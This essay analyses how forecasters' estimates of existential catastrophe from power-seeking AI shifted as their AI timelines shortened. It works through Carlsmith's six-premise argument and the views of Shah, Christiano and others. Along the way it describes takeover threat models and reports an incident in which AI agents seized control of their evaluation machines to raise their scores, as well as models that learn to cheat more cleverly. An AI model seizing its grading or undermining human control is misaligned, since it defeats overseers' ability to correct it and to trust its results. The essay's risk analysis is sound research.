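In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the argument for catastrophe into six premises. He worries about what he calls APS systems, named for three properties. They have *advanced* capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out *plans* to achieve objectives. They are also *strategically aware*, meaning they understand what they could do with more power over people and the world.

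Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the product of all six is the probability that the whole argument holds.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
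| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first premise is close to an arrival probability, F(2070). The other five multiply to a conditional risk, c, of 7.9%.

The 5% already includes whatever optimism Carlsmith took from the critiques. He wanted the report to respond to objections such as Shah's and Garfinkel's, and both commented on earlier stages of the work. He did not assume that AI systems maximise a utility function or treat a sudden takeoff as essential to the argument. His reasons for doubting individual premises include points from the critiques. He thought the second premise might be false because collections of specialised systems could do most tasks without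 strategic planning. On the fourth, he expected a good number of "warning shots", failures that alert people before the really damaging ones. On the fifth, he thought people might contain even a trillion-dollar failure, especially if takeoff was slow.

The report also came out ten months after GPT-3 and discusses it, so GPT-3's release can't be new evidence behind the rise in Carlsmith's estimate, although later models could be.

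Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He did not regard this as an independent check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

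### What it takes to pass 10%

Carlsmith added his new estimate to the report in three notes dated May 2022. None of them gives a reason for the change or a new probability for any premise. In the note beside the six premises, he says that his "probability estimates" have shifted, which could include the 65% he gave for the arrival of advanced AI.

Shorter timelines alone could not have raised the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities above 10%. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, the estimate would have risen to 7.9%, the maximum under the 1/F(T) limit. To exceed 10%, the product of the other five probabilities would also have had to rise by a factor of at least 1.27. If he had left the probability of feasibility by 2070 at 65%, the conditional risk would have had to reach about 15%, nearly twice its original value.

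| Change to the 2021 numbers | Estimate for 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Arrival rises from 65% to 78% | 6.2% |
| Arrival rises to 78% and premise 3 from 40% to 50% | 7.7% |
| Arrival becomes certain | 7.9% |
| Premises 2 to 5 rise to 95%, 48%, 77% and 48%, with arrival still at 65% | 10.4% |

The 78% is an increase of one-fifth, the same proportion by which Cotra raised her figure for 2050 in August 2022. The third row also accounts for lost research time. When Carlsmith explained his 40% for the third premise, he said that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. Someone who expects to have fewer years could reasonably find the premise more likely. Raising it by ten percentage points, to 50%, still leaves the overall estimate below 8%.

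Small changes in the premises can change the estimate a lot because it is the product of many probabilities. In the last row, the estimate doubles even though no premise rises by more than 15 percentage points.

Timelines alone could explain a figure just above 10% if Carlsmith started from more than 5%. He said that he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by systems that fall short of his APS definition. That could put his starting point at 7.1%. If these extra scenarios also become more likely when AI arrives sooner, certainty that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 would raise his estimate to 11%. To get above 10%, he would have to have come to think this was at least 91% likely, and nothing in the notes suggests a change that large.

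### His own explanation

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) explains that he noticed a problem with the 5% soon after the report came out. He had given a 65% chance that such systems would be developed, so the 5% implied a 92% chance that things would be all right if they were. He did not expect to feel that confident about a machine that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, let alone about billions of them. He expected to be "very scared. More than 8% scared."

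In a footnote to *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith says that he edited the report "to this effect", which connects this explanation with the notes of May 2022. By his own account, he raised c because he worked out what his existing numbers meant and found that he didn't believe them, not because he had learned anything new about when AI would arrive.

The 8% slightly understates the risk the report implies if APS systems arrive. Its first premise is only that people will be able to build them, and Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that they would have no strong incentive to. If we count only the cases where both premises hold, the arrival probability is 52% and the conditional risk is 9.9%. Carlsmith's point still holds, because he expected to be much more frightened than 10% as well. But with his other premises unchanged, even certainty about these two would have left his estimate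 just short of 10%, so shorter timelines alone could not have raised it above that.

His timelines may still have shortened. His 65% arrival probability drew on Open Philanthropy's research, including Cotra's 2020 model, and Cotra published her own revision three months after his notes. But Carlsmith doesn't mention a change in that probability in either the notes or the essay. In the essay, he does mention short timelines as a reason for worry, in an invented example where someone's estimate is a little higher if the next generation of AI turns out to be impressive. He does not apply this to his own revision, so attributing his higher estimate to faster AI progress goes beyond the explanation he gave.

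He also said that recent language models hadn't surprised him much, at least intellectually. He had known about scaling laws and expected the models to improve fast. If he had thought this progress more likely than not, seeing it happen could not justify doubling his estimate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of catastrophe given some evidence is at most the original probability divided by the probability of the evidence.

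One commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* doubted that the progress had been so predictable. Around 2018 to 2021, some people had reasoned from OpenAI's claim that the computation used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so they expected that either AGI would arrive before then or progress would stall. The doubling time was probably six to ten months, and each unit of computation also achieved more than the early scaling laws had suggested. The results of 2022 were therefore real news about timelines for anyone who had accepted the earlier reasoning, though Carlsmith did not say that he had.

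He was not certain of his explanation either. He asked himself whether he had seen enough worrying evidence after 2021 to justify more than doubling his estimate, answered "Maybe", and then offered the alternative that he had simply been wrong. He was also writing two years after the report, shortly after GPT-4 appeared, so hindsight may have affected his memory of how much progress he had expected. The 8% doesn't depend on his memory, because anyone can calculate it from the numbers he published in 2021.

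When *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* first appeared, a commenter raised a similar objection. He found it strange to study the question carefully and end up about 95% confident that there would be no catastrophe, when the world looked to him like it was heading for one. He suspected a *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. They also often forget that if the early premises are true, the later ones become more likely. Carlsmith replied that an argument with few premises can make it hard to see how many things have to go wrong, but he conceded that a figure above 10% was within his range, especially without the 2070 deadline. The extra worry Carlsmith later expected to feel when facing APS systems could be a sign of the same fallacy, since imagining that the systems exist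 means taking the first premise seriously before judging the rest.

### How much more worried should a person expect to become?

Carlsmith's main rule in the essay is that, to be consistent, you should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that your probability for something will later become x times as high. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%. Someone at 1%, the top of Garfinkel's 2020 range, should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

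The rule holds because a consistent person's present estimate, p, must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood. If there is a probability q that the estimate will rise to x × p, this possibility contributes q × x × p to the average. No estimate can be negative, so the other possibilities cannot reduce the total. That means q × x × p cannot exceed p, so q cannot exceed 1/x.

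Carlsmith shows that a consistent person can predict the direction of a future change in their confidence, though many people believe otherwise. In his example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise to 100%. The small chance of a fall to zero balances the large chance of a small rise.

An example he took from Katja Grace works the same way. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign after one mile. So there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. You can expect to become more worried even though you think you will probably survive.

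The example has the same structure as F(T) × c. The waterfall stands for the arrival of advanced AI, and its size determines whether that arrival is catastrophic. With Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, the chance that there is a waterfall is 65%, and the chance that it kills you if it exists is 7.9%. He could consistently have predicted a 65% chance that his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9% as APS systems became feasible, and a 35% chance that it would fall to zero as 2070 passed without them. This is the largest rise that the 1/x rule allows with a probability of 65%. A rise past 10% requires either evidence that the waterfall is bigger than expected or a mistake in the original numbers.

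Getting steadily more worried is therefore reasonable if a person thinks advanced AI is likely but not certain, and if evidence that it is coming arrives before evidence about how dangerous it is. The risk of a car accident on a planned trip changes in a similar way. It rises slightly as the departure time approaches and nobody cancels, then falls as the remaining drive gets shorter, and the driver gets little warning before an accident.

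If evidence about the danger arrives early, people who think catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to be reassured. They should expect, for instance, that researchers will get better at understanding AI systems, or that tests for deception will find nothing. Carlsmith suspects that his 5% estimate committed him to thinking he was already about as worried as he would ever be, and he wishes he had asked himself whether he believed that. He considers it an open question how early the evidence about AI will arrive. Some clues should appear in advance, but things could also look fine until shortly before they go very wrong.

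People who accept the takeoff critique, and so expect early, visible failures as Garfinkel and Shah do, should expect to learn how large the risk is as advanced AI approaches. They have less reason than others to expect their worry to climb steadily over that time. If their worry climbs anyway, either the evidence has been worse than they expected or their first estimate was too low.

The rule can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which of them to change. Carlsmith warns against keeping an estimate low just to look consistent with an earlier one. The earlier estimate may have been made without a considered view about future evidence, in which case it is better to admit the mistake. The rule also fits poorly with how his worry varies from day to day. A consistent person at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, yet in 2021 his central estimate moved between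 1% and 10% with his mood. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so a different part shapes the answer each time.

### Can fear felt up close be trusted?

Carlsmith's explanation depends on treating the fear he expects to feel as evidence. He illustrates this with GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Beforehand, they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. When they meet the model and find that it is scary smart, they are shocked and raise their estimate to 50%. If they had foreseen this reaction and trusted it, their estimate would have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, from the start.

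Until they correct it, the mismatch could cost them money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. Today they would agree to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, because they expect it to be worth only $20 in that case. Once they have seen that GPT-6 is scary smart, they think the ticket is worth $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

The obvious objection is that the shock may make people's estimates less accurate. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump when they board the plane. They should not raise their estimate now, because they have good reason to think the later one will be less accurate. People who worry about AI might also be prone to panic, and might judge the risk better beforehand, while they are calm.

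Carlsmith replies that it is a judgement call, but that he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen much more of what AI is like. He compares this to the way a soldier on the ground knows what a casualty is, even though a journalist may have the accurate number of casualties. He also thinks that if he one day meets an AGI and finds it less frightening than he expected, his present self should count that as evidence too. People sometimes react surprisingly little to advances they had expected to fear, partly because they get used to new things quickly.

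The soldier is a weak example here because he may understand better than the journalist how terrible a casualty is without knowing better how many there will be. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires the journalist's kind of knowledge. Direct experience of an advanced system could also improve the estimate by showing how well people can understand and control it. But in 2021 Carlsmith had no such experience. He could only predict how he would feel, and that prediction couldn't include information he had not yet gathered.

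The prediction could still expose an inconsistency between his numbers and his beliefs, but it doesn't show which premise he had given too low a probability. If he now thought that AI systems were more likely to pursue goals of their own, or that people would respond badly to warnings, he would be giving up some of the optimism that came from the critiques. But if he thought only that multiplying six cautious probabilities had produced too low a result, he could accept the critiques as much as before.

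## Did other researchers raise their estimates as their timelines shortened?

Paul Christiano raised his estimate. In September 2026 he warned that people might lose control of AI within a few years, citing faster progress as one reason. Rohin Shah did not raise his, and at the end of 2025 he still thought catastrophe unlikely, for much the same reasons as in 2019. Both cases are harder to judge than Carlsmith's, because his two estimates covered the same event and deadline.

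### Shah

In August 2019, Shah put the chance of a good outcome by default at about 90%, which implies a risk of about 10%. In December 2021, he summarised Carlsmith's report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), a research digest he wrote for, and assigned his own probabilities to its six premises before looking at Carlsmith's. Multiplied together, they gave a 3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He then decided that his probability for the fourth premise, that power-seeking systems would cause more than $1 trillion of damage, was too low, and raised the total to about 4%. He attributed the difference from Carlsmith's 5% to his greater optimism about possible remedies, but called such differences tiny compared with the uncertainty.

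Subtracting 4% from 10% would suggest that Shah became much less worried while other people's timelines were shortening. But the two figures answer different questions:

- The 2019 figure has no deadline, while the 2021 figure stops at 2070.
- The 2019 figure covers only human extinction, while the 2021 figure also covers permanent disempowerment.
- The 2019 figure assumes no extra help from longtermists, while the 2021 figure allows for whatever people do about the problem.
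- The 2021 figure leaves out any catastrophe that does not satisfy all six premises.

The wider event makes the 2021 figure higher, and the other three differences make it lower. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter reports that Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, also thought the six-premise method biased the total downwards. Shah used that method for his 4% but not for his 10%.

The 2070 deadline and ordinary imprecision are enough to explain the gap, so Shah may not have changed his mind. If he gave advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2070, which fits his 50% chance by about 2039, a 10% risk without a deadline becomes 8% by 2070. He had also said that on another day he might have answered 95% instead of 90%, which would make the risk 5% without a deadline and 4% by 2070. Shorter timelines also couldn't have added much to the later figure by making AI more likely to arrive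 before the deadline. On the same assumption, certainty that it would arrive by 2070 would raise the figure only from 4% to 5%.

Shah's later interviews are more informative about his reasons. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said he thought nobody had a very compelling argument that AI made by machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. The interview appeared in June 2023, three months after GPT-4. Shah had expected progress to speed up. He said some of his colleagues were confused that everyone was reacting so strongly to developments they had found predictable a year or two before, and that he partly shared their confusion. People who expect progress have little reason to revise their timelines when it comes. But he did feel more urgency, and he favoured a worldwide slowdown if somebody could enforce one.

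Some of Shah's colleagues at DeepMind reacted more strongly. He told Wiblin and Harris that researchers who had come to do interesting machine learning, without thinking much about AGI, now found it "a lot more visceral" that somebody might build it fairly soon. They had become more receptive to the same arguments about risk, since people who expect AGI within their careers have more reason to listen. Shorter timelines can therefore raise c in a way unrelated to lost research time. Shah described this effect only in general terms, so its size is unknown.

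By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview published in June 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that he saw no "particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment "is the thing that happens by default". He thought the arguments made it plausible, which was enough to justify his career, but that each had significant holes as an argument that it was likely. He also expected people to see many of the problems in advance and act on them. He accepted that a treacherous turn would make this harder, since safety methods tested on weaker systems have to keep working on stronger ones.

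These are close to the reasons he gave in 2019. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the good behaviour of current language models reassured him, he answered "not particularly". He had worried from the start about supervising systems whose reasoning people could no longer follow, and he thought existing models had not reached that point. So the apparent friendliness of GPT-3 and its successors did not lower his c, though it did lower some other people's.

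Shah also still expected a gradual takeoff. According to Wiblin's summary, he thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, would probably happen eventually but take several years. He distinguished AI as a tool from AI as a population. A tool such as a microscope makes researchers more productive without changing how growth works, whereas AI systems that produce ideas across a whole field, and that anyone can copy, would add to the number of researchers. He considered most current systems tools. Chip designers had switched from drawing circuits by hand to using software without setting off explosive growth. He also expected the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient.

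Shah's general view, then, was much the same in December 2025 as in 2019, although his numbers can't confirm it.

### Christiano before 2026

Christiano wrote the best-known case for gradual takeoff, but he did not publish a figure for how far it had lowered his own estimate. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, explains why he was more optimistic than researchers at MIRI. He started from the idea that few problems can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, since 20 separate problems of that size would leave only about 12% of the value. He also thought there were several "saving throws", further chances for things to go well if something went wrong. Shah summarises this and similar interviews in *Why AI risk might be solved*, and adds that the optimists all hoped machine-learning researchers would try to fix the problem as evidence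 of it grew.

The 10% in that argument is an expected loss of value, which could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. It therefore can't serve as the earlier figure to compare with a later estimate of the probability of takeover.

In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed Christiano at "10 - 20%" without saying what event this referred to. The same list had Lifland at 35%, half a year after his table of risks by arrival date came to 50%. He was most likely answering a different question. Lists like this are a poor way to track anyone's views over time.

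Christiano was more careful in his own 2023 figures, which separated takeover (22%) from mass death (20%) and a ruined future. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* assigns seven of the 22 points for takeover to cases in which the AI that people build does not take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover follows some day. The other 15 are for takeover by AI that people build themselves. Of the 20 points for mass death, 11 are for deaths from takeover and nine are for deaths from war, terrorism and similar causes.

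His timelines had already shortened by then. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If he meant roughly the same kind of AI both times, F(2040) had risen by a factor of 1.6. This period matters most for comparing GPT-3 with the critiques, but without a takeover estimate from before 2023, we can't tell how the shorter timelines affected it.

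### Christiano's warning

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) says that he now sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These estimates account for everything he expects people to do, and he said they did not come from a model. They imply that the annual risk rises from 4% in the first year to an average of about 6% in each of the next two.

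He gave two main reasons:

1. AI may soon automate AI research completely. He thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of it, there could be more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence.
2. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. He had long considered it possible in theory that this would lead them to undermine human control and hide the evidence. Recent incidents suggested to him that it was more than a theory.

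If the 22% Christiano gave in 2023 applied whenever AI arrived, his estimate for a takeover by 2030 would have been 0.15 × 0.22, or about 3%. In 2026 he gave 15% for an irreversible loss of control by September 2029, four to five times as much for a slightly earlier deadline. The comparison is rough because the two events are not identical, but they are similar enough for a difference this large to be meaningful.

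Earlier dates could explain all or nearly all of the increase, depending on which takeovers the forecast covers. If the conditional risk is still 22%, a 15% chance of losing control by 2029 requires a 68% chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then. That is high, but not absurd for someone who thinks AI research could be fully automated within months. However, the 22% includes seven points for takeovers further down the line, which may not belong in a three-year forecast. Without them, the conditional risk is 15%, and powerful AI would have to be certain to arrive by 2029. Christiano's range of several months to several years does not allow that certainty, so in that case the conditional risk must also have risen.

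Christiano did not say how much of the increase came from each reason. But thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his most obvious error was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated", and that this was already true a year earlier. He also put the chance of superintelligence within one year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. thezvi thought the world Christiano described was remarkably close, apart from the timing, to the one Christiano might have described in 2016.

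His view of takeoff has also shifted, at least by implication. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) calls him a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled world output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his economic test, because output would not have doubled over four years first. In 2018 he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He now puts the chance of superintelligence within a single year just as high, assuming developers do not slow down, and later years add to it.

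Other parts of his 2018 view have held up. Weaker systems came first and failed in public, but the response has disappointed him. The optimists of 2019 hoped that researchers would fix the problem as evidence of it grew, whereas he said in his 2026 statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

In his statement, he refers to the "continued difficulty" of alignment, which suggests that the expected progress had not happened, rather than that the problem had turned out to be of a new kind. According to the introduction to his November lectures, current fixes fall short partly because models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

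So Christiano changed his view of timelines most explicitly, of alignment in part, and of takeoff by implication. His case still can't show what share of the optimism from the critiques was offset by shorter timelines, because there is no earlier estimate from which to measure how far the critiques lowered his.

### Two months later

*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the text of three lectures Christiano gave in Toronto in November, opens with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that humans make today. In that situation, anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said any number for the risk would only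 express somebody's opinion.

He did compare the risk to a coin flip, but only for a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can. He hoped the actual probability was much lower, because he did not expect people to do that, although he still considered it exceptionally high. The 22% from 2023 already allowed for people taking care, so comparing it with this 50% does not show that his estimate doubled.

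The lectures include a small before-and-after comparison, which is otherwise rare. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano said that two months earlier he had thought a sustained acceleration of AI progress was 50% likely, and that he now thought it about two-thirds likely, with low confidence in the data. He cited a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each, of which AI systems now completed around 40% acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year before. He also said that AI had achieved more in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), this alarmed him because the same could happen in machine learning, which resembles mathematics but is messier and depends more on computation.

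If the whole risk of losing control depended on a sustained acceleration, and nothing else changed, raising the probability of that acceleration from one-half to two-thirds would raise each of his September figures by a third. The three-year estimate would go from 15% to 20%. That increase would come from timelines alone, over an interval short enough for memory to be reliable. But he did not give these revised figures himself. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, which would also fit an estimate of 4%, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio.

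His wording varies about as much as his numbers. One evening he spoke of material risk within six to 12 months, and the next evening he said six to 18, according to BetaKit. His position may also affect what he says. One commenter on the September statement thought that becoming a director had softened his tone, while another found the statement stark by his earlier standards.

### Why Shah and Christiano differ

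Shah spoke nine months before Christiano's statement, before the Hugging Face attack and the mathematics results of October 2026, so they may differ partly because they had seen different evidence. But they also disagree about how AI training works and how faster progress affects safety, and whether shorter timelines should raise c depends on the second question.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that developers might accidentally train AI to deceive, and that this might even be likely. But because developers reward a system for what it achieves over a week or a month at most, he expected it to learn to cheat for a high score within that period. Taking over the world would make sense only for a system with a far more ambitious goal. He saw no reason to predict that such a goal would develop by default, though he could not rule it out.

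Christiano thinks the pursuit of high scores could be dangerous enough. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation. According to the introduction to his lectures, this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. thezvi expects many readers to doubt the central claim, that such an incident could grow until people could not recover. On a hard enough task, seizing control of the grading is the best way to get a good grade, and an agent may then need to protect that control. But it might also lose interest once it had its reward, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

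The attack fits Shah's prediction as well as Christiano's fear. The agents cheated to get a good score, as Shah had said such systems would, and the two missing steps are the ones he doubts. Someone who already shared his doubts learns from the incident mainly that agents can do a lot of damage without a long-term goal.

The other disagreement is about speed. Shah thinks alignment research looks very much like research on making AI more capable, so an AI system that speeds up one should speed up the other, as long as companies are willing to provide the computation. He made an exception for governance, which takes different skills and which people may not want to hand over to AI. In 2023 he also argued that safety researchers benefit most from time with highly capable models, so a pause could plausibly take useful time away from them if it did not also delay the most dangerous systems. For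 someone with these views, earlier arrival removes some of the less valuable years and leaves c nearly the same.

Christiano expects an intelligence explosion to make alignment technically harder and to quickly make failure more harmful. For him, faster progress raises both F(T) and c, so the same news about timelines should change his estimate more than Shah's, even if both fully accept it.

### Garfinkel, Cotra, Grace and Ngo

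For these four, the comparison lacks a second figure, though any of them may have given one.

Garfinkel's estimate of 0.1% to 1% covers a whole century, so shorter timelines could hardly raise it. If he reported a risk of several per cent today, the increase would have to come mostly from a change in c.

Cotra is the reverse case, since her revisions were about dates. One estimate of conditional risk from her in 2020 and another in 2022 would be enough to do the whole calculation.

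The number beside Katja Grace's name in the Astral Codex Ten list comes from the machine-learning researchers who answered her survey. For her own position, the list only refers readers to her case for being less pessimistic.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, took part in the same debates, but the comparison includes no estimate from him for either date.

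### The cases together

The table also includes Carlsmith and Chan. A dash means that there is no figure to compare, not that the person never gave one.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Reason given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | About 10%: extinction by AI working against humans, no deadline (2019) | About 4%: existential catastrophe through Carlsmith's six premises, by 2070 (2021) | No reason for a change; more optimistic than Carlsmith about remedies | Figures not comparable; general view unchanged in December 2025 |
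| Christiano | 22%: AI takeover, no deadline (2023) | 4% in one year and 15% in three: irreversible loss of control (September 2026) | Faster progress, continued difficulty of alignment, recent incidents | Rose for near deadlines; not comparable without a deadline |
| Carlsmith | About 5%: existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, by 2070 (2021) | Above 10%: same event and deadline (2022) | The first figure implied more confidence than he had | Rose |
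| Chan | No figure (2018) | "Substantially decreased" (2024) | More people working on the problem, governance, simpler methods may work | Fell |
| Garfinkel | 0.1–1%: existential catastrophe from AI, next century (2020) | – | – | Not comparable |
| Cotra | – | – | – | Not comparable |
| Grace | – | – | – | Not comparable |
| Ngo | – | – | – | Not comparable |

Two estimates rose, but only Christiano's rose for a reason that involved timelines, and he announced the increase six years after GPT-3. Chan's estimate fell while his timelines shortened by at least 15 years.

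Counting published opinions would be misleading, because people who change their minds are more likely to write about it. Suppose 6 of 20 researchers raise their estimates and 14 keep them. If 3 of the 6 publish something, but only 2 of the 14 do, readers will conclude that most researchers raised their estimates, when fewer than a third did.

Christiano's record shows how this can happen. In his introduction to the lectures, Wiblin says that Christiano had published little in recent years, part of which he spent as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. There is little public record of what he thought in 2024 and 2025, and he began to speak often once he was alarmed. News organisations then reported his alarm in several languages. A researcher who decided in the same months that 4% was still about right would have had little reason to announce it.

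Selection can also work in the other direction. Jenner's post prompted Chan's, so one published change of view can lead to another. Employers and funders may influence what people are willing to say. Shah works for one AI developer, and Christiano sits on the board that oversees another, though both say they speak for themselves. Infobae reports Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation.

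## Do groups with shorter timelines give higher estimates?

Surveys avoid some of this selection because the organisers ask everyone in a group, whether or not they have changed their minds. Researchers can compare people at a single time to see whether those who expect advanced AI sooner also give higher catastrophe estimates. They can also ask a group the same question again years later to see whether its estimates rose as its timelines shortened.

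Neither comparison alone can show that shorter timelines raise risk estimates. People who are very impressed by AI may expect advanced AI soon and also think it dangerous, even if neither belief depends on the other. When a group's timelines and risk estimates move together over several years, the events of those years may have influenced both. The group's membership may also have changed, which can move the average even if nobody changed their mind.

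### Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's 2021 report gave their own probabilities for his argument, and a public spreadsheet collects them. The reviewers all considered the same event and deadline, so their numbers are unusually easy to compare. F(2070) is again the probability of the first premise, and c is the total divided by F(2070). The last column shows the total each reviewer would have reached with their own F and Carlsmith's c of 7.9%.

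| Reviewer | F(2070) | Total by 2070 | c | Total with Carlsmith's c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 7.9% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2% | 2% | 7.1% |
| Soares | 85% | above 77% | above 90% | 6.7% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% | 6.1% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% | 5.9% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | 5.9% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% | 5.1% |
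| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% | 5.1% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% | 4.3% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% | 0.8% |

The reviewers' totals differ by a factor of nearly four million, but they would have differed by a factor of ten at most if the reviewers had disagreed only about timelines. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both gave a total of 2%, although one gave advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2070 and the other gave it 90%. Lifland and Nanda gave the same probability of arrival as Carlsmith, but their totals were 30% and 9%, while his was 5%.

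Among ten of the twelve reviewers, timelines account for just under a quarter of the variation in the totals. This figure comes from using logarithms to divide the variation between F and c, much as for a single person's change of view. It excludes Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer, who thought catastrophe almost impossible and whose estimates greatly widen the range. With all twelve included, timelines account for none of the variation, because these two gave the lowest totals even though they thought advanced AI was likely to arrive.

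The six reviewers with the shortest timelines have a median total of 7%, compared with about 3% for the other six. But their median c is 9%, compared with 10% for the others. In this small group, the people who expected AI sooner did not generally think it would be more dangerous once it arrived. Their totals were higher mainly because they multiplied a similar c by a larger F.

Soares is the most obvious example of short timelines paired with a very high estimate, but his timelines explain little of that estimate. His arrival probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's, while his total is 15 times as high. With Carlsmith's 65% for arrival and his own c, his total would still be about 59%. He disagreed with the case for gradual takeoff. He expected civilisation to respond so incompetently that people could fail even if alignment was not especially hard, and he thought they would not react adequately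 to warning shots. He also saw only a narrow range of capability in which an AI system could do great damage but people could still correct it.

Kokotajlo, whose median date was 2030, likewise thought there were many ways a suitable warning might not come. His total shows that the premises don't always determine the estimate. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

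Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner and Wallace had the longest timelines, and each had other reasons for optimism. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that do not seek power, and gave Carlsmith's third premise a probability of 15%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. His total of 0.4% is within the range of 0.1% to 1% he gave in 2020 for the next century. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, his total would have risen only to 1.3%.

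### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts. Over four months they made forecasts and tried to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts. The tournament ended at the end of October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

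The experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The AI specialists among the experts also expected some AI capabilities somewhat earlier than other participants did. The group with shorter timelines therefore gave the higher estimate, even after the two sides had four months to try to persuade each other.

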